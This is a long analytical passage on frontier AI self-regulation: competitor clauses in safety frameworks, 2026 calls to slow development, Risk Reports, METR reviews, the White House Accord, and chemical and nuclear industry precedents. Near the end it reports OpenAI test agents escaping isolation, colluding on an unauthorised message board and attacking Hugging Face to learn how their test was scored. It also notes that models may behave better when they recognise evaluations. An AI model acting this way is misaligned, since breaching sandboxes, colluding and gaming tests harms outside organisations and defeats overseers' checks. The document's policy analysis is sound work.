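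Anthropic also has to explain itself if it uses its rivals' behavior as a reason to continue. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must describe how its capabilities and protections compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Its board and the trust that helps govern it must both approve the decision. These rules can't stop Anthropic from relying on the argument that others are worse, but they require it to make that argument openly.

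Karnofsky expects the competitor promises to have little effect, good or bad. He sees them as signals of Anthropic's intentions and doubts that they could solve a coordination problem. Developers know too little about one another's protections, and even about the models their rivals use internally, to be sure when the promises' conditions are met.

### Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma

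Some people who saw the new policy before Anthropic published it asked Karnofsky whether the company was announcing that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He said the comparison doesn't fit. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

This differs from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because the firms don't both want an agreement, though in each case a lax firm profits from its rival's restraint. In the two-firm example, both would accept a binding agreement, because each prefers the 7 it gets when both are strict to the 4 it gets when both are lax. Now suppose that one firm ignores the expected harm, perhaps because it thinks the danger is imaginary. It values both firms being strict at 8 and both being lax at 10, so it has no reason to sign an agreement, and only a fine of more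 than 2 + t would make it strict.

If Karnofsky is right about even one capable developer, the whole industry is unlikely to pause voluntarily. His critics reply that Anthropic's announcement could make restraint less likely. When firms do best by matching each other, each acts on what it expects the others to do, and a company known for caution has just told the others not to count on it to stop alone. Some critics had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises and objected more to its attitude to regulation. They thought the company treated weak laws as bad luck instead of something it could help change.

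Karnofsky answers that no frontier developer would have paused for long under such a policy. If so, the old promise falsely reassured rivals and governments, and dropping it early was more honest than waiting until it became inconvenient. He also says Anthropic would not want to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

Statements from the months after the rewrite suggest that many people in the industry want a joint slowdown. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, Quartz (2026) reports. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. A market-leading developer said it expected to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare.

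A month later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories didn't speak for their employers, and a single unwilling company could still undermine a voluntary pause. But their statement makes it harder to believe that the whole industry sees restraint by others only as a chance to get ahead.

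On both readings, an agreement needs legal penalties. Developers in a true prisoner's dilemma need them to keep the agreement, and the penalties must be even larger if some developers don't want an agreement at all. Karnofsky's denial therefore weakens the case for relying on a voluntary pause and strengthens the critics' demand that Anthropic campaign harder for regulation.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat lax rivals

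OpenAI made its safeguards depend on other companies before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

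The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may do little to stop one. Suppose every developer had the same clause and one released a model with very weak safeguards. Each of the others could reduce its own protections to slightly above that level if it judged that this would add little risk. A developer could easily conclude that, because an attacker who can already use the weakest model gains little from access to another.

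In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute to it. It said that some protections have much less social value if only one developer uses them. It recommended these protections to the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not say how many others would be enough, or promise to announce a decision not to adopt them.

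Meta's definition of danger had a similar result. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Once a rival's model could give the same help, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled the plan.

OpenAI's clause is the most precise about when a developer may become less strict. Of the four companies, only Anthropic describes when a competitor's good practice would oblige it to become stricter. All four, however, left themselves a way to avoid being much stricter than everyone else if that would greatly disadvantage them. A legislator who hopes that companies will follow voluntary frameworks under pressure should take these clauses seriously, since they describe how the companies expect to behave.

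### The September 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers to improve AI more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

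Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one. It promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other steps were for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone, and he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

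Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day in a post: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, although Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had all backed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

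The exchange fits the two-firm example well. A developer that lets in evaluators gives up some secrecy but loses few customers, so Anthropic could offer to do it alone and OpenAI could match the offer within hours. Either company could lose its position by slowing down, and Amodei proposed that only as a joint step.

OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow the development of its new model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), published days before Amodei's essay, described a company that wanted the race to slow but was looking for someone else to slow it. Altman then said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident in American developers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Like Amodei,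 he said that pacing did not mean stopping. He also backed independent auditors and shared standards (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The delay was a real sacrifice, because a share sale would have raised a great deal of money. It removed one source of pressure to grow quickly, but it didn't limit what OpenAI could train.

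On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he also called for global standards. The pledge in that title, that OpenAI itself would slow down, went further than Amodei's essay, which had treated a slower pace as a matter for the whole industry. OpenAI still released Astra, followed by an updated version in mid-November. Those releases don't prove that it broke its word, since it might otherwise have moved even faster. Without a stated limit on the rate of progress, outsiders have nothing to compare its pace with.

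The promise about evaluators has had a clearer result. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and that the White House accord signed in September recommended similar steps for the industry. He also proposed that a law include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily and hoped to make those steps more formal over time.

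At the end of November, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, were still asking AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The heads of the leading companies had endorsed a slower pace eleven weeks earlier but had not settled how slow it should be.

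Competition explains part of the delay. Huamani and Chan also list the profit motive and resistance from President Trump, whose administration did not want to lose America's lead over China. Antitrust law is another obstacle, and the waiver Amodei wanted from the US government would not remove it in Europe (Constantin, 2026, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety tests. The Lawfare article makes the same argument about a coordinated pause, where it considers the problem most acute. Companies that would be strict if they could rely on one another may therefore stay lax because they are afraid to discuss an agreement. A government could remove that fear much more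 easily than it could write a full safety law, although developers with a large t would still be tempted to cheat.

### Free-riding inside an agreement

Even after companies agree on a standard, some may enjoy the reputation it brings without following it. Some of the best evidence comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public trust in chemical companies everywhere. By the end of the decade, the main American trade association had adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and protecting workers, and members reported on their own progress.

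*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. The study covered about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms, both members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. American law required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. King and Lenox gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release. A firm scored badly if its facilities released more than that. This let them compare large firms with small ones and follow each firm over time.

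The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their line of business. They had more to gain from a better reputation and more room to improve. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

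Pollution fell across the industry in those years, so an association that looked only at its members' totals could have called the programme a success. The comparison with non-members showed that members improved more slowly, but it has limits. Firms reported their own emissions, and the programme might have prevented accidents that do not appear in pollution figures. Firms also chose whether to join, and those that did may have had other reasons to improve slowly.

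Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for that choice in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using more than 3,000 plants and data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Two studies with different methods thus found that an agreement without penalties did not make its members cleaner, and may have let some of them do less without drawing criticism.

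A group of frontier AI developers would be much smaller, and its members would watch one another closely, which should make free-riding harder to hide. They would also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But a free-rider benefits from a shared reputation, because the public gives it some credit for the others' care. Researchers could find the free-riders in the chemical industry because the law made both members and non-members publish comparable figures every year. AI developers publish no such figures about the safety of their models.

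## Verification: how anyone can tell that a standard is kept

Without comparable figures on AI safety, an outsider judging whether a developer meets a standard has to find out whether the company did what it said, whether its protections work, and whether its models are capable enough to need them. Most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

### Whether the company did what it promised

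Promises about procedure are the easiest to check. If a company says it will test its models every three months, an auditor can compare the dates. In October 2024, Anthropic published a short list of its lapses during its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It had completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

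Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and changed its policy to allow six months between tests instead of three. That may have been sensible, since a rushed test can miss things. But the same company wrote the list, decided how much each lapse mattered and set the new deadline.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger lapse in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats took place on platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the gap was still open when the company published its first Risk Report in February, and the report did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its February risk rating from very low to low. It said the discovery suggested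 "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Testing the public version of Claude would not have revealed the gap, because the filters worked there. Finding it required a list of every way people could reach the models, and Anthropic's own risk assessors had left one out. In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labelling firms.

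Tips from employees can help in the same way. Under the current RSP, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the officer who runs the policy, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover results, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without discovering that it had missed 133 million conversations.

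### Whether the protection works

A filter can be switched on everywhere and still fail against a clever attacker. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company judged the result. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its findings with those of outsiders who had attacked the biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had been met, but the outsiders' findings gave it a real standard of comparison because they earned money by finding jailbreaks in the company's filters.

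A search for jailbreaks can prove that a filter is weak, but finding none doesn't prove that it is strong, because the searchers may have missed something. A better automated attacker makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Tests of a model's behavior can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations and says that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. An auditor who repeated the tests would get the same misleading result.

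### The zone of ambiguity

It is hardest to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic wrote its first thresholds, it expected tests to give a fairly clear answer. It now describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic gives biology as an example. The company's quick tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they do not show that it is high. A model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide an inexperienced person through months of difficult laboratory work.

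Some invented numbers show how a good test can stop being useful. Suppose that, before testing, experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model could really help someone make a weapon. Models with that ability pass a biology quiz 99 percent of the time, and models without it pass 5 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.3 percent, and if it passes, the chance rises to about 83 percent.

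Now suppose developers train their models on more biology, and models without the dangerous ability pass the same quiz 90 percent of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that a model has the ability from 20 percent to only about 22 percent. A failure would still be reassuring, but few models would fail.

A harder and more realistic test would help, such as a trial in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model. But the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was slow, and its results were ambiguous. By the time a slow trial ends, few attackers would still choose the model it tested.

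Anthropic has had similar trouble with models that do AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a separate report on the danger that the model might sabotage its work, so that it would not rely on those judgements alone.

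More access would not necessarily resolve such a case, since an auditor who saw everything might also conclude that nobody knows. The outcome then depends on how the standard treats doubt. A developer must protect a model whose risk is unclear if the standard requires protection until the developer shows that the risk is low, but not if it requires protection only once someone has shown that the risk is high. Anthropic chose the first, more cautious rule for Claude Opus 4. An industry body would have to get every member to accept that rule, including those that expect to lose customers because of it.

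### What a Risk Report contains

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published its evidence mainly in Risk Reports. Each report covers all the models the company had released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if the company determines that their risks from misbehavior or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe its tests and protections, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

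The August report breaks its case about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, into separate claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it already knows about would probably do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. Further claims concern how well monitoring and other defences would work if Anthropic were wrong. Critics can therefore say exactly which claim they reject. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch mistakes but can't do much to settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

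Williams and Freund value the Risk Reports for their transparency and hope other companies will publish their own, but note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Readers see the tests that Anthropic chose to run and describe. The contractor chats show how a report written in good faith can still omit something important.

### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, but it must consult its board and, since April 2026, get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers need experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also wants them to have good reasons to be candid, so it says they should not depend entirely on AI companies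 for their income and reputation.

These reviewers see much more than the public does. The public version of a report may omit trade secrets and information that would help an attacker, but in a full review Anthropic can withhold text only for legal reasons. Anthropic may split the report among several reviewers, as long as every part goes to at least one of them.

The reviewers assess whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning sound, explain where they disagree, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. They also say whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them.

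The timing limits what a review can achieve. The reviewers receive a report after Anthropic's executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment. By then the public may have been using the models for months. Anthropic says it will work towards getting the full review before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

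A full review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether a model can automate enough AI research to count as highly capable. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this test. At least 200 employees receive the complete report and could object if the public version seemed misleading.

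The Trust can also ask for a review when neither condition applies. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report and that it should at least for the next one. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. If that was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic can no longer publish a heavily redacted report without outside review.

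### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic sought outside review before it was compulsory. The non-profit evaluator METR has examined several of Anthropic's reports, and the results suggest that a reviewer can disagree with the company that chose it.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR studied that section of the report along with non-public material from the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticizing the argument, which can be weak even if the risk is low. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

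METR had less material when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, readers who see only favorable reviews published on such terms cannot know whether the company blocked an unfavorable one.

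Evaluators got better terms in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators study the information and publish their conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations.

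METR sent six people to Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

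The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Few outsiders could have made that judgement without knowing how Anthropic's researchers used the models day to day.

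Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

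The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR does not sell Claude and has shown that it will criticise the company. But METR works there because Anthropic invited it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second evaluator can't repeat METR's work, an honest mistake may go unnoticed.

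Inside access did not remove the ambiguity either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic's arrangement with METR covers one company. Standards set by industry agreement now have their own system of checks under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

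The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they agreed to establish:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
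- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and all the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The controls should address cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems on their own. Each later layer is meant to catch failures in the earlier ones. For Anthropic's contractors, the first layer would be the weapons filter. The internal team should notice that the filter is off on one platform. If the team has forgotten that the platform exists, the external auditor has a chance to ask about it, and the board committee has to make sure someone turns the filter on.

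This only works if the auditor knows what to look for, and the accord sets no capability thresholds and doesn't define an adequate control. One company could hire METR and give METR's staff desks and internal tools, while another could hire an accounting firm to interview managers for a week. Both could say they had an external auditor. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find. The planned Standards Authority might help by certifying auditors, but it does not exist yet.

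Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is voluntary and deliberately light-touch. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer has signed it.

The signatories have since set some deadlines that the public can check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they will hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. On this schedule, companies will choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards that the auditors will apply.

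The government does some checking of its own, but the public can't see how. In August 2026 the main developers met officials at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the result as a new voluntary framework for how the government will vet frontier models before release. The White House planned to share the details only with a select group of companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Hiding individual test questions makes sense, because a developer could train a model to answer them. But if the whole framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what passing it shows about a model.

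METR had already tried a more informative way of checking several companies at once. For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR asked whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. A single evaluator that asks four rivals the same questions can notice when one lacks a protection the others have. The accord does not require companies to share an evaluator.

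### Scoring companies from public documents

The accord resembles an earlier set of promises whose results researchers have already studied. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists promises to test models internally and externally before release, protect them from hackers and insiders, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. Some of the promises called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that nobody had said who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

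In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had met them. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Many also did poorly on giving outsiders a way to report flaws. A zero on security meant that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections in the rubric, not necessarily that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have some reason to keep their defences secret, because the details could help thieves. But a company can usually say that it has hired an outside firm to test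 its security without explaining how to get in. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they keep their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

For the December 2025 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, a panel of experts graded eight developers on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people, no company received higher than a D.

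The institute is not a neutral observer. Techkoll reports that the institute criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. But its panel had ranked Anthropic first a year earlier. The experts relied mostly on what the companies had chosen to make public, though some companies also answered a questionnaire.

Scores like these are good at showing what companies have failed to publish. Anyone can tell without inside access that a company has not released a safety framework it promised, and a low grade may embarrass the company into acting. The scores are much less useful for checking whether a published description is true. In the spring of 2026, a careful scorer would have given Anthropic credit for filtering out help with biological weapons, because the company had described its filters at length, but could not have known about the contractors. Ranking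 companies on disclosure may also favor a firm with a large policy team over one that is equally safe but writes less.

### What investigators learned from the July 2026 break-in

Inside evidence made a large difference after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. From the outside, the incident was a break-in by OpenAI's software.

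METR then investigated the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

Hugging Face could not have learned all this from its own computers. It might have traced the commands that reached its systems, but the agents' discussions and written reasoning were evidence about what happened on OpenAI's side. METR's findings also affect what a safety standard should require. If a single agent had broken in, a stronger barrier around OpenAI's tests might have been enough, but because the agents cooperated, developers also have to watch for communication among agents that are meant to work alone. And if the agents cared mostly about how they would be scored, hiding the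 answers better would not remove their reason to attack.

A model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of why it acts, so the finding about motive is less certain than the numerical findings. METR described its investigation as brief, and the investigation began after the harm was done. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI might have seen the message board earlier, although the company's own staff had the same opportunity.

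Some important evidence was not in the agents' records. On the day of the White House Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor would need to interview employees and read internal messages to learn this. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. Outsiders know about these cases mainly because the companies chose to report them, so comparing the totals could favor the company that looked least carefully.

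### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies began to check one another's safety through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another serious accident at any power station could shut down the whole industry. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named after this shared danger.

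INPO sends a team to each power station about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who know from their own work what a well-run control room looks like. They spend about two weeks watching operators at work, interviewing them and examining the equipment. INPO then grades the station from 1, the best, to 5. The reports are confidential, but the chief executives of the member companies learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

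A bad grade also costs money, because the companies insure their stations through a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Even a finance director who knows little about reactors therefore has a reason to care about the inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a station down.

The case of Peach Bottom, a station in Pennsylvania, suggests that the regulator matters most. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the station privately for years, but the plant's managers did not change enough. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the station to shut. INPO then put strong pressure on the company that ran it, and the company's chief executive left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had acted.

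AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear, because all the large companies could face harsh laws if one of them caused a disaster. They also have employees with the expertise to inspect a rival. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. That plan was much narrower than an INPO inspection, which covers the whole workplace.

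Competition makes such inspections harder for AI companies. When the power companies founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories under regulated prices, so they lost little by showing a visitor from another company how they ran a reactor. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth billions of dollars. Anthropic would not let METR publish evidence that might speed up its competitors, so it is very unlikely to show the same evidence to the competitors themselves. Independent evaluators suit AI better, provided enough of them have the necessary skill.

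Nuclear inspectors also have better measures to work with. They can count unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses, and compare one reactor with others of a similar design. AI evaluators have to interpret ambiguous results from models that change every few months, so a grade from 1 to 5 would be hard to defend.

No insurer has comparable influence over frontier AI. Federal law requires nuclear operators, but not AI developers, to carry insurance, and an insurer would struggle to price a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. No federal agency can yet shut down an AI company's models the way the commission shut down Peach Bottom. Until one of the three bills before Congress passes, a developer whose auditor finds serious faults can keep its models running while its board decides what to do.

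## Speed and strictness: how fast good practice spreads

As long as the US government has no power to order an unsafe model off the market, the public depends on good practice spreading from one developer to the next. It has to spread quickly because new models arrive every few months. OpenAI published safety reports on GPT-4o in August 2024 and on o1 in December, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November 2026 OpenAI released an updated version of Astra, a model it was still developing in August. If a developer releases a major model every four months and a safety practice takes 16 months to reach it, the developer will release four models without that practice.

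### From Anthropic's framework to xAI's

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later, on 18 December 2023, with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed after eight months, Meta after 17 and xAI after 23. Anthropic has written that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed "within a few months", which is accurate for OpenAI but loose for Google DeepMind.

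It is hard to say how much of this was imitation, because OpenAI had a rival's example, an outside proposal and pressure from governments all at once. About five weeks after Anthropic published a framework, OpenAI announced that it was working on one. METR had proposed such policies earlier in 2023, so OpenAI could have taken the idea from there. OpenAI made the announcement in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an update it wrote for a British government summit, and in the same document reported on promises it had made that July.

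Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit opened in Seoul. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term for these policies. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, suggested that the company might have rushed to publish something before the summit.

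The contents support that suspicion. Another post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the company often used the word "aim" and never "commit". Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of protection against misuse, but did not say which test results would trigger them. Anthropic's RSP had specified this. So after eight months, Google DeepMind had copied the outline of the RSP without the part that could delay a model.

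xAI's first attempt was weaker still. The draft that xAI published in February 2025 applied only to "future models not currently in development". Where the limits on dangerous abilities should have been, it had entries such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI promised an update within three months but missed its own deadline of 10 May, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. It published the final version on 20 August.

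By then xAI had replaced the placeholders with some real limits. A model was allowed to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the limit on dishonesty was no stricter than the example in the draft. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie.

How fast documents spread may be a poor guide to how fast actual protections spread. OpenAI switched on stricter biological safeguards when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two months after Anthropic installed its filters on Opus 4. That gap was much shorter than Meta's 17 months, but OpenAI was probably not copying Anthropic. Earlier that year, it had judged that its deep research tool, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The two companies had similar models and similar evidence, and each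 had a policy that required it to act.

### What the Seoul deadline added

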